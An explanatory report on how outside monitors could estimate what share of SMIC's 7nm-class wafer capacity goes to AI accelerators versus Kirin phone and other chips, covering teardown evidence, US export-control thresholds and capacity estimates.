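# Telling AI accelerators from smartphone and other chips on shared 7nm production lines

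## What is made on SMIC's 7nm-class lines?

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies). Its most advanced processes, N+1, N+2 and N+3, belong to the 7nm class. The label refers to a generation of technology, and no feature on the chip has to measure seven nanometres. Export controls keep extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China, so SMIC runs all three processes without them. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's leading foundry, uses EUV to print the finest layers of its chips.

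Huawei is the best-known customer on these lines. Its design arm, HiSilicon, designs Kirin smartphone processors, Kunpeng server processors, Ascend AI accelerators and various networking chips, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a laboratory study from the research firm SemiAnalysis. An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built mainly for the matrix arithmetic of AI models. Kirin and Ascend chips pass through the same kinds of machine, so knowing how many wafers SMIC processes is not enough to determine how much AI hardware it produces. Dividing the total among products is the problem of attribution. It faces every monitor, meaning any outside analyst, government, treaty inspector or other party trying to establish the AI share of production.

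### From blank silicon to finished chip

Production begins with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. Foundries usually state their capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month.

To make one layer of a chip, the fab (the factory that processes wafers) deposits a thin film on the wafer and covers it with a light-sensitive coating, the resist. A scanner shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a patterned plate, and its lenses shrink the pattern onto the resist. One exposure covers a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm, the exposure field, which has room for several phone processors or a single large accelerator die. The scanner repeats the exposure across the wafer. A developer washes away the resist that the light has altered, and an etcher cuts into the film where the resist is gone. Other machines implant atoms, fill the trenches with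 metal and polish the surface flat. A 7nm-class chip needs dozens of these rounds, first for the transistors and then for the wiring above them. The masks for one design, one or more per layer, make up its mask set.

SMIC's scanners use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and a single exposure cannot print lines that repeat much more closely than every 80 nm. Ahmad and Wagner cut through a Kirin 9030, the N+3 phone processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro, and found that its fins, the upright ridges of silicon that carry the current in each transistor, repeat about every 32 nm. They infer that SMIC prints sacrificial lines that repeat every 128 nm and halves the spacing twice. For each halving, the fab coats the lines with a film, etches the film away everywhere except on their sidewalls, and removes the original lines, leaving two new lines for each old one. This technique, called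 multi-patterning, substitutes for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography but requires more masks and steps and creates more chances to misalign one layer with another.

After the last layer of wiring is added, the wafer holds a grid of dies, the rectangular pieces of patterned silicon that will become chips. A tester probes each die to find which ones work. The share that work is the yield, which depends on die size and on defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer. A saw separates the dies, and a packaging plant mounts the good ones on a carrier that connects them to a circuit board. Memory is also added at this stage. Phone processors get ordinary mobile memory on top, while most leading accelerators get stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the logic die on a silicon interposer, a slice of silicon wiring.

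In its model of Huawei's output, the research group Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished accelerator that contains it. The gap can be much longer, because a company can store finished dies and package them later. The wafers a fab is processing now may therefore not correspond to the chips its customer is selling now.

### Why one line can make both

The same scanners and etchers can make both phone and AI chips. The mask determines the pattern, and the machine's recipe determines how the pattern gets into the wafer. A recipe is a stored list of settings, such as light dose and focus for a scanner or gases and time for an etcher. Wafers travel around a modern fab in sealed boxes of up to 25, and boxes of different products queue for the same tools, so a scanner can print a Kirin layer in one hour and an Ascend layer in the next.

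Chips made on the same process also share much of their structure. Ahmad and Wagner note that the process and its library of standard circuit cells generally fix the spacing of the lower layers, while the spacing and number of upper wiring layers vary with the design. Phone processors differ widely in this upper wiring, which may make it hard for a monitor to use it to recognise an accelerator. The Kirin 9030 has fine wiring up to its eleventh metal layer, while the Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on a comparable process, has coarse wiring by its ninth.

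To switch from a phone processor to an accelerator, SMIC changes the mask set, adjusts the recipe (including the number of upper layers) and sends the wafers to a different test program and a different kind of packaging. The expensive equipment stays in place. But each design is specific to one process, so Huawei cannot move an N+2 chip to N+3 without redoing the layout and buying new masks. Each wafer is also committed to one product from its first patterned layer, so a decision to favour AI changes wafer starts at once but chip deliveries only months later.

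### Phone, PC and mining chips

The strongest evidence about these lines comes from teardowns. A laboratory buys a finished product, opens the chip and measures it under an electron microscope. It can then identify the process, and usually the foundry, from the combined spacings of the fins, gates and wiring.

The earliest publicly recorded 7nm-class product from SMIC is a bitcoin-mining chip from MinerVa Semiconductor, with no connection to Huawei. TechInsights, a reverse-engineering firm, wrote only that SMIC "appears to have used" 7nm technology in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. It dropped the hedge in *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, after a closer comparison with TSMC's equivalent, and its report catalogue lists the chip's process as N+1.

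Phones followed in August 2023, when TechInsights opened a Huawei Mate 60 Pro and concluded from its measurements that SMIC had made the Kirin 9000S inside on N+2. Ahmad and Wagner also assign two successors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, to N+2, though SemiAnalysis has not taken a 9020 apart itself. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reports measurements that put the X90, a laptop processor, on N+2, contradicting rumours that year that it was SMIC's first N+3 chip. TechInsights first confirmed N+3 in December 2025, in the Kirin 9030 (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025), and SemiAnalysis independently reached the same result.

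Huawei's newest phone chip is harder to match to a process. In autumn 2026 the analysis firm Kurnal Insights published photographs of the Kirin 9050 Pro, which consists of two stacked dies of equal size, one for computing and the other for memory cells and cache. According to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, one online commentator reads the photographs as showing that the computing die is made on N+3 and the memory die on N+2. This is one person's interpretation of images, which is much weaker evidence than a measured cross-section. If it is right, each of these phones uses two SMIC processes, and a monitor who assumes one die per phone will undercount the silicon that phones consume.

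Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026) reported in October that Huawei put shipments of products with Kirin chips since 2023 at more than 100 million. Notebookcheck noted at the launch of two recent PC processors, the Kirin XE90 and X90 Plus, that Huawei had withheld their detailed specifications, so assigning them to a particular process would be a guess.

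### Accelerators and server chips

For AI chips the physical evidence is thinner, and some of it points away from SMIC. SemiAnalysis's *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) made the most definite claim in October 2024, that SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of the Ascend 910B's main compute die on N+2 and N+3. The N+3 part is hard to reconcile with TechInsights' finding eight months later that N+3 had still not appeared in a product, unless those wafers were trial runs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* was more careful and described the 910B as "allegedly manufactured by SMIC". Its die photographs show fewer cores than on the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made. They establish that Huawei redesigned the chip, but not who manufactured it.

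Teardowns of Huawei accelerators have found TSMC-made parts inside. Shen, in *TSMC chips in Huawei AI accelerator cast doubt on SMIC's capabilities*, reported one by TechInsights, and Strom, in *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C*, reported another. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls. These findings don't rule out SMIC as a supplier, because Huawei has shipped accelerators with dies from both foundries. An Ascend on the market is therefore no proof that a SMIC wafer went into it, whereas a Kirin 9000S or 9030 is.

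Sources disagree about whether the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, is made on N+3. Epoch AI places its compute dies on that process, which is also used for the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) argued that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips, because dies so much larger than a phone processor would yield badly on a new process that depends on multi-patterning. This objection is more about cost than possibility, and Huawei may have partly addressed it. Epoch AI reports that the 950 has smaller compute dies than the 910C, probably to improve yield, and that one version was already in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. That evidence makes the assignment to N+3 plausible, but the assignment comes from an analyst's account of Huawei's roadmap rather than physical examination of the chip.

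Other designers compete for the same wafers. Cambricon, a Beijing chip company whose largest customer is ByteDance, relies on N+2 for its Siyuan 590 and 690 accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. It is less clear which other companies have chips made on these lines. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports how many companies are seeking capacity, but some of them may not have obtained any.

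The available evidence suggests that Huawei's Kunpeng server processors and the switch chips that link Ascends into clusters are not made on these lines. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believe that TSMC makes both, the switch chips through shell companies. They add that if Huawei lost that route and had to move production of its networking chips to SMIC, those chips would use wafers that would otherwise go to Ascend.

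| Chip | Use | Process | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerVa7 | Bitcoin mining | N+1 | Teardown | TechInsights |
| Kirin 9000S | Phone | N+2 | Teardown | TechInsights |
| Kirin 9010, 9020 | Phone | N+2 | Analysts' account | Ahmad and Wagner |
| Kirin X90 | PC | N+2 | Teardown | TechInsights |
| Kirin 9030 | Phone | N+3 | Two independent teardowns | TechInsights; Ahmad and Wagner |
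| Kirin 9050 Pro | Phone | N+3 and N+2 | One reading of die photographs | IT之家 |
| Ascend 910B | AI accelerator | N+2, perhaps N+3 | Analysts' account | Patel and colleagues |
| Ascend 910C | AI accelerator | 7nm-class | Analysts' account; TSMC dies in a teardown | Patel and colleagues; Strom |
| Ascend 950 | AI accelerator | N+3 | Analysts' account | Epoch AI |
| Siyuan 590, 690 | AI accelerator | N+2 | Press report | Tom's Hardware |

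### When AI chips displaced phones

*AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production* (Potkin and Zhu, 2024), a Reuters story from February 2024, is the clearest public account of the two product families competing for the same equipment. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Huawei relied on one facility for both its Ascend and its Kirin chips, and two of them said that low yield was limiting output. As a result, they said, Huawei had prioritized Ascend and slowed production of the Mate 60 phones, which it hoped would be temporary. The sources did not disclose when this began, the story does not name the facility, and Huawei declined to comment.

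Two other sources said the bottleneck had also affected the MDC 810, a driver-assistance computer with an Ascend chip, and Chinese carmakers had to delay flagship models because of the production problems.

People with inside knowledge reported the shift in wafer allocation but gave no quantities, and an outsider would have struggled to see it in the figures of the time. Would-be Mate 60 buyers complained of month-long waits, which could have reflected either a shortage of processors or strong demand. Huawei was the best-selling phone brand in China in the first two weeks of 2024, for the first time in more than three years, according to the data provider Counterpoint. Phone sales alone would have suggested that Kirin's share of the wafers was growing.

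The priority does not seem to have lasted as a fixed rule. By September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues described Ascend's share of SMIC's capacity as relatively low, since small mobile processors made better business sense at the yields SMIC was getting. They added that this could change quickly.

### Two buildings, one cleanroom

Reuters wrote of one facility, but it is unclear what counts as one facility at SMIC. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between the buildings. For production purposes, they regard the pair as a single fab with a continuous cleanroom.

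As of October 2024, US law treated the two buildings as separate. The US government had put one of them, which works on advanced logic for AI chips, on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. The other could freely import a wide range of tools on the basis that it ran only older processes. Patel and colleagues clearly think the track between the buildings makes this distinction meaningless. They document that the track exists but only infer that wafers move along it, and they publish no count of wafers or of the steps performed in each building.

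Because the two fabs are connected, monitoring has to cover both buildings and the track between them. A wafer could enter the unlisted fab, cross to the listed one for its most demanding layers, then return and leave from the unlisted fab. Counting wafers only at the listed building would miss it, while adding the counts from both buildings could include it twice. An inventory of scanners in the listed fab would also understate what the advanced line can use.

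An account of 7nm-class production may have to cover firms other than SMIC. Patel and colleagues describe neighbouring plants among the firms they link to Huawei. For example, the unlisted start-up Pengjin was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic. Ahmad and Wagner report that by June 2026 SMIC was licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction.

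### Three levels of access

How much of this a monitor can work out depends on how much access the fab and its government allow. With the least access, the monitor has only public information: teardowns, die photographs, company announcements, satellite images and whatever insiders tell journalists. These are often enough to establish that a chip exists and which process made it, but quantities are harder to establish. Examining one Kirin 9030 under a microscope gives good evidence of how every Kirin 9030 is made, but it doesn't show how many wafers SMIC allocated to them.

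At the next level, the fab declares its records, which could include wafer starts for each product, the mask sets in use and shipments of dies to packaging plants. Accurate records would show directly how much of the lines' output went to each product. A monitor who cannot enter the fab can still check the records against each other and against public evidence. For example, the monitor can check whether the declared Kirin wafers could have supplied the phones Huawei sold, after allowing for yield and dies in storage. Consistent records may still omit a product entirely.

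At the highest level, inspectors on site could compare the declarations with the masks, wafers and machines, and watch the track between the buildings. SMIC and Beijing would have the most reason to refuse this level, because an inspector close enough to identify a product is also close to the recipes and customer designs that SMIC most wants to protect.

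## Where can the line between an AI chip and other logic be drawn?

To work out what share of SMIC's wafers goes to AI, a monitor first has to decide which chips count as AI chips. It is easy to count an Ascend 950 in a server rack and exclude a Kirin in a phone, but server processors, network switches, car computers and small chips that only run already trained models are harder to classify. US export controls attempt to draw the line in detailed legal terms. They combine a measure of how fast a chip does the arithmetic used in AI models with an estimate of how many transistors it contains. A factory can make that estimate without knowing what the chip is for.

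### Performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains both. The bureau is the part of the US Department of Commerce that administers export controls, and its main entry for AI chips has the number 3A090. The entry relies on a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

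TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third. Matrix arithmetic consists almost entirely of this step. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the step as two operations in datasheets, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the TOPS or FLOPS figure they advertise. Bit length is the size of the larger of the two numbers multiplied. Many chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels that advantage. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score applies. The total is the sum of the scores of all processing units on the chip, and it excludes any speedup from skipping zeros in the data.

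Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres, leaving out any dies with older, flat transistors.

A chip belongs in the strictest category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The density condition covers smaller chips, which a buyer could install in larger numbers. A second category, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips. Both categories exclude any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker did not design or market for data centres.

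Epoch AI lists the Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of 8,000 (1,000 × 8 or 2,000 × 4), well above the 4,800 threshold. The chip has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each, so its performance density is about 10. The package also seems to contain input-output dies, which would lower the density if they use modern transistors, but the TPP is high enough to put the chip over the line whatever its density.

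If all the circuits on a phone processor's die could together perform 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a generous allowance for a chip of the Kirin 9030's class, its TPP would be 50 × 8 = 400. On a 140 mm² die, its performance density would be about 2.9. The chip would need to be four times as fast to reach even a TPP of 1,600. On these figures, the Ascend has 20 times the phone chip's TPP but only about three and a half times its density, so TPP distinguishes the two chips much more clearly.

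TPP is weak as a test because the bureau's instructions base it on the highest processing rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A foundry cannot determine that rate by inspecting a wafer, and a dishonest customer has an incentive to understate it.

### The foundry due diligence rule

From October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign, whatever the customer said about its performance. By January 2025 the bureau had concluded that this was inadequate. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the 3A090 thresholds, and a customer could order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes prevented a foundry from analysing its customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from a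 design file anyway. A CSIS think-tank analysis, *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, also describes false performance claims as hard for fabs to detect. Huawei had recently obtained Ascend dies from TSMC through another Chinese design firm, Sophgo.

The January 2025 rule, usually called the foundry due diligence rule, starts from the process used to make the chip, which the foundry always knows. When a foundry or packaging firm exports a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors such as FinFETs, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and was designed or marketed for data centres. As published, the rule required a licence to export such a chip to any destination unless the exporter could overcome the presumption. If the rule were applied to SMIC's 7nm-class lines, exporters would have to presume that every chip made there,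 including every Kirin, is an AI chip.

An exporter can overcome the presumption with a datasheet or other statement from an approved designer that gives a TPP and performance density below the limits. The bureau's initial list of approved designers had 33 names, including Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Statements from "authorized" designers also count. This is a provisional status for companies with headquarters in Taiwan or in certain mostly allied countries and no parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Authorized designers must agree to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips. The foundry reports this to the bureau every quarter, along with each product's name, its model number if known, and the quantity sold. The rule is a useful precedent for a monitor because it obliges a foundry to declare part of its output product by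 product.

If the designer has neither status, the exporter can rely on a transistor count. The final package must contain fewer than 30 billion transistors, and only the foundry or an approved packaging firm may attest to that. The foundry may do so only if it packages the die outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. The bureau initially listed 24 approved packaging firms, including ASE, Amkor and TSMC. Companies that apply for either approved list must agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

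The attesting company can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. The bureau accepts that this may greatly overstate the true number, but a result below the limit is enough to show that the chip is under it. For a close case, the company can instead count the transistors by running standard design-checking software on the chip's layout file. Either way, it must add up the transistors on all the advanced logic dies in the package, so dividing a large accelerator into several small dies does not lower the count. Memory stacks are not counted.

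Until 2027, a package may contain up to 30 billion transistors, with or without HBM. A package without HBM may contain up to 35 billion if exported in 2027, and up to 40 billion if exported from 2029 onward. The text has no separate figure for 2028.

If a package exceeds the limit, the presumption remains and the exporter has to treat the chip as controlled, even though the test hasn't shown it to be an AI chip. The test is for clearing chips, and it is meant to err on the side of caution.

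### Is the rule still in force?

The presumption is still in force, though its legal footing was unclear for over a year. The worldwide licence requirement behind it first appeared in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce that rule. In an August 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) warned that foundries might conclude that the due diligence requirements had lapsed too, and asked the bureau to state clearly that they had not.

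Most practitioners seem to have assumed that the rule applied. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, described it as still in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security was also administering it. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After the deadline, an applicant can remain authorized for only 180 days. The bureau expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests for its opinion and 20 more approved designers.

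The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, but kept the presumption for foundries and packaging firms. It also gave designers in places that need a licence for advanced AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects chips from designers who are neither approved nor authorized, and the ways still open to a designer depend on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

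There is less evidence about how the rule has worked at TSMC. In its letter, the House Select Committee on China says that foundries including TSMC have followed the rule "to our knowledge", but it doesn't explain how it knows or say how many orders were refused or chips reclassified. It also asks the bureau whether companies ignoring the rule have caused any diversion, so it evidently didn't know. When TSMC packages a customer's die itself in Taiwan, it can calculate the transistor count from its own records. The committee is more concerned about unpackaged dies that TSMC might ship to unapproved designers outside China, because someone else then decides what goes into the package.

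### The transistor test on SMIC's N+3 process

A monitor could apply only part of the rule to SMIC. Companies with headquarters or parent companies in China cannot join either approved list, and a foundry's own attestation is valid only for dies that it packages outside China, so nobody in Huawei's usual supply chain could give a statement that the bureau would accept. The monitor could still use the rule's arithmetic if it had an independent source for the die areas.

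Ahmad and Wagner put the density of N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. They calculate this from the measured sizes of two standard circuits, weighting a simple logic gate at 60 per cent and a storage element at 40 per cent. At that density, a chip reaches the limit of 30 billion transistors with about 265 mm² of logic (30,000 ÷ 113.4). The table applies the same density to Huawei's chips, using die areas from Ahmad and Wagner and from Epoch AI.

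| Silicon on N+3 | Logic area | Approximate transistors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | About 140 mm² | 16 billion | Below the limit |
| Ascend 950, one compute die | About 400 mm² | 45 billion | Above the limit |
| Ascend 950, both compute dies | About 800 mm² | 91 billion | Above the limit |

The Kirin would have to be almost twice as large to reach the limit, and even a single Ascend die would have to be a third smaller to fall below it. Moderate errors in the areas or the density would therefore not change either result.

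The limit in square millimetres depends on the process. N+2 has taller circuit cells and wider spacing between transistor gates. The dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner report imply a density of roughly 93 million transistors per square millimetre, if nothing else in the cells differs, which would put the limit at around 323 mm². A monitor therefore cannot tell whether a 300 mm² die is under the limit without knowing which process made it.

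Multiplying density by area could also understate the number of transistors on a die that is mostly cache, because memory cells can be denser than ordinary logic. The bureau's explanation mentions only that the result may be too high. In the Kirin 9030's largest cache, Ahmad and Wagner measured about 25.5 million bits per square millimetre (counting a million as 2²⁰). At six transistors per bit, that is about 160 million transistors per square millimetre. Whole chips rarely come near that density, since much of their area goes to wiring, external connections and other sparse circuits.

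### Chips near the line

The transistor test is too broad to exclude large server processors. These can need more than 265 mm² of logic, often spread over several dies, so the test would count Huawei's Kunpeng processors as AI chips if SMIC made them on N+3. TPP usually distinguishes them correctly because most of their silicon consists of general-purpose cores and cache, but it is less reliable when designers build matrix units into the cores. Checking whether a chip is meant for data centres doesn't help, because server processors are also meant for them.

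Switch chips can produce the same false positive. They do hardly any multiplication, so their TPP is close to zero, but they can be large enough to fail the transistor test. Some monitors may want to count them anyway, because Huawei's largest systems depend on connecting many weak chips. Epoch AI describes one that joins 384 Ascends across 16 racks. These monitors would be counting AI infrastructure, and including switch chips in a count of accelerators would make the AI share look larger without adding any computing power.

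Whether a car chip counts as a data-centre accelerator depends on what the buyer does with it. If a driving computer's processor performs 400 trillion 8-bit operations per second, its TPP is 3,200. That is high enough for 3A090.a if the chip is compact, but the exclusion for products outside data centres removes it. A monitor who used TPP without that exclusion would wrongly count the chip as a data-centre accelerator, while one who applied it would miss any chips that someone bought and put in servers. The transistor test can make either mistake too, because it depends on the chip's size and not on where the chip is used. This is a practical problem with Huawei, whose MDC 810 driving computer contains an Ascend chip.

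The transistor test can miss small inference chips, which run trained models but do not train new ones. The Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 10 per square millimetre of compute die. A single die with the same ratio would reach a TPP of 1,600 at 160 mm², and a data-centre version that size or larger would fall under 3A090.a. On N+3, however, the die would have fewer than 30 billion transistors at any size below 265 mm². Between those two sizes, a packaging firm could truthfully attest to a low transistor count for a chip that the performance thresholds would control. A real chip would need some of its area for external connections, so the gap is probably narrower.

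The thresholds show the same gap. A chip that only just meets both conditions, with a TPP of 1,600 and a performance density of 5.92, has 270 mm² of logic, or about 31 billion transistors on N+3. The two tests therefore agree almost exactly for a barely controlled chip made by SMIC. A design with more performance per square millimetre can be smaller, and the transistor test will miss it.

HBM is an even worse marker for Huawei's current products. Epoch AI believes that the 950PR, the version of the Ascend 950 for the early, computation-heavy stage of inference, uses a cheaper type of memory. It bases this partly on a purported photograph in which the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. It estimates that 750,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends Huawei makes in 2026 will be 950PRs, so a monitor who counted only packages with HBM would miss half the accelerators. The transistor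 test would still catch the 950PR. Its limits are looser for packages without HBM, but on N+3 they are equivalent to about 309 mm² in 2027 and 353 mm² from 2029, far below the 950's 800 mm².

Every recent Kirin contains a small AI block related to the Ascend. Ahmad and Wagner identify an Ascend neural processing unit on the Kirin 9030, with one "Lite" core and two smaller "Tiny" cores. The Kirin 9020 had one of each. If any AI circuitry made a chip an AI chip, all of Huawei's phone wafers would count and the AI share would be close to 100 per cent. Using either TPP or the transistor test avoids this error, because the AI block is a small part of a small chip.

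Phone processors may not stay below the transistor threshold, though. The rule adds up the transistors on all the advanced logic dies in a package, and Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro has two stacked dies. Two N+3 dies as large as the Kirin 9030's would have about 32 billion transistors, enough to put a phone chip on the AI side of the line. If one die were made on N+2, the total would be about 29 billion. Some of these transistors may not count, since it is debatable whether the 9050 Pro's memory die is a logic chip under the rule.

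### A definition for counting wafers

Purpose defines an AI accelerator better than any of these thresholds, so the term still means a data-centre chip built mainly for AI arithmetic, whatever its size or memory type. This includes the 950PR and small inference chips for servers. Phone, PC and server processors, switch chips and car chips count as other logic, though switch chips are worth listing separately because so many go into AI clusters.

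The thresholds then serve as evidence. A TPP above 1,600 in a data-centre product is a strong sign of an accelerator, unless the chip is a server processor with large matrix units. More than 30 billion transistors in a package is a reason to find out what the chip is. A lower count is good evidence that a chip is not a large accelerator, but only if the monitor knows what else is in the package. For example, four 200 mm² N+3 dies would each fall below the threshold, with about 23 billion transistors, but together they would match the Ascend 950.

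Some die designs may be used in both servers and cars. A monitor with shipping records can divide the wafers for these designs by destination. Without such records, the monitor should report a range, from counting none of the shared wafers as AI to counting all of them.

The AI share is the fraction of 7nm-class wafers that carry dies for accelerators. These dies include any input-output dies made on the same lines, which use capacity even though they do no matrix arithmetic.

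## How much 7nm-class capacity is there, and is any of it reserved for AI chips?

A monitor needs the total number of 7nm-class wafers to work out the AI share, but that total is uncertain. Published figures for 2025 and 2026 range from fewer than 20,000 to about 60,000 wafers a month, and SMIC does not publish its own.

### Three estimates

The lowest figure comes from a February 2026 report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarises. Nikkei's sources said China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of chips at 7nm and potentially 5nm performance levels, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Some described a plan to add another 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, which covers the same report, gives these figures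 as wafer starts per month.

Five months earlier, Patel and colleagues had estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. Tom's Hardware cites a slightly higher 2025 figure from a SemiAnalysis model, roughly 50,000 across fabs in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. CSIS has also reported a target of 50,000, but a target is weak evidence of what SMIC has built.

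The third estimate comes from a client note by the bank UBS, quoted in Tom's Hardware. UBS had heard in industry discussions that the "combined capacity expansion" of several advanced fabs could be 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or more in 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025.

| Source | Published | Wafers a month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, via TrendForce | February 2026 | Fewer than 20,000 | Production in all of China, 7nm and possibly 5nm |
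| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 45,000 at end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | Capacity at SMIC only, 7nm and below |
| UBS, via Tom's Hardware | Early 2026 | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 | Total or added capacity at several "advanced" fabs |

Nikkei's figure covers the whole country, so it should be at least as high as a figure for SMIC alone. It is probably so low because Nikkei's sources were describing production, while SemiAnalysis was estimating capacity. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment before it could get the supporting equipment, so some of those machines might not form production lines in 2026. An analyst who estimates capacity from equipment purchases would count such machines long before they process a wafer. Zhao did not say which processes the machines were for, though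 Tom's Hardware presumes they are advanced tools.

The UBS range is hard to use because "expansion" could equally mean total capacity or capacity added each year. Tom's Hardware reads the figures as total capacity at 28nm and below, which would leave considerably less for the 7nm class, but the sentence it quotes does not mention 28nm. UBS had also heard of a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. If fabs added 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025, 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026 and the same again in 2027, they would add 130,000 to 170,000 in all, which is close to the target. If the figures are totals, capacity would have to almost triple in 2027. The figures are therefore more likely to be yearly additions, in which case they can't be compared with the other two estimates.

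SMIC's wafer capacity can't be calculated from a list of its machines alone. The same machines can process fewer wafers a month as products move from N+2 to N+3, because N+3 needs more work per wafer. Ahmad and Wagner measured a spacing of 32.5 nm in the finest wiring layer of N+3, which is 19 per cent tighter than on N+2. That puts the N+2 spacing at about 40 nm, which SMIC can print by halving the spacing of an 80 nm pattern once, while 32.5 nm takes two halvings.

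For 2026, a monitor can reasonably assume a 7nm-class capacity of 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. In Patel and colleagues' baseline scenario, Ascend production needs at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month. That would be a third of capacity at the top of the range and all of it at the bottom.

### What SMIC discloses

SMIC reports its total capacity every quarter in 8-inch (200 mm) wafers. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 1.117 million wafers a month, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. A 12-inch (300 mm) wafer has 2.25 times the area, so this is equivalent to about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month. 7nm-class capacity would be 4 to 12 per cent of the total, if the reported figure includes it.

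SMIC's total capacity is growing, but the company doesn't publish the growth by process. AnySilicon, a semiconductor industry site, reports that SMIC added about 8,000 12-inch wafers a month in the second quarter, and Zhao expected an increase of around 40,000 over 2026. The SemiAnalysis forecast implies that 15,000 of those would be in the 7nm class. That is possible, but SMIC could also meet Zhao's figure without adding any advanced capacity. SMIC's total might also leave out any fab owned by an associated company. 凤凰网 notes that SMIC put $1.3 billion into associated companies in the third quarter without naming the recipients, though at least some of its associates are investment funds.

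SMIC also reports utilisation, the wafers it produces as a percentage of estimated capacity. It was 93.7 per cent in the second quarter and 97.3 per cent in the third. These percentages allow a rough test of whether idle lines could explain the gap between Nikkei's figure and SemiAnalysis's. If SMIC included 45,000 wafers a month of 7nm-class capacity in its total but used only 20,000, its other lines would have had to run at about 99 per cent of capacity in the second quarter and 103 per cent in the third to reach the company average. Idle lines are therefore unlikely to explain the gap by the autumn, unless advanced production had risen well above 20,000 wafers a month by then. Unfinished lines could still explain it if SMIC leaves them out of its reported capacity.

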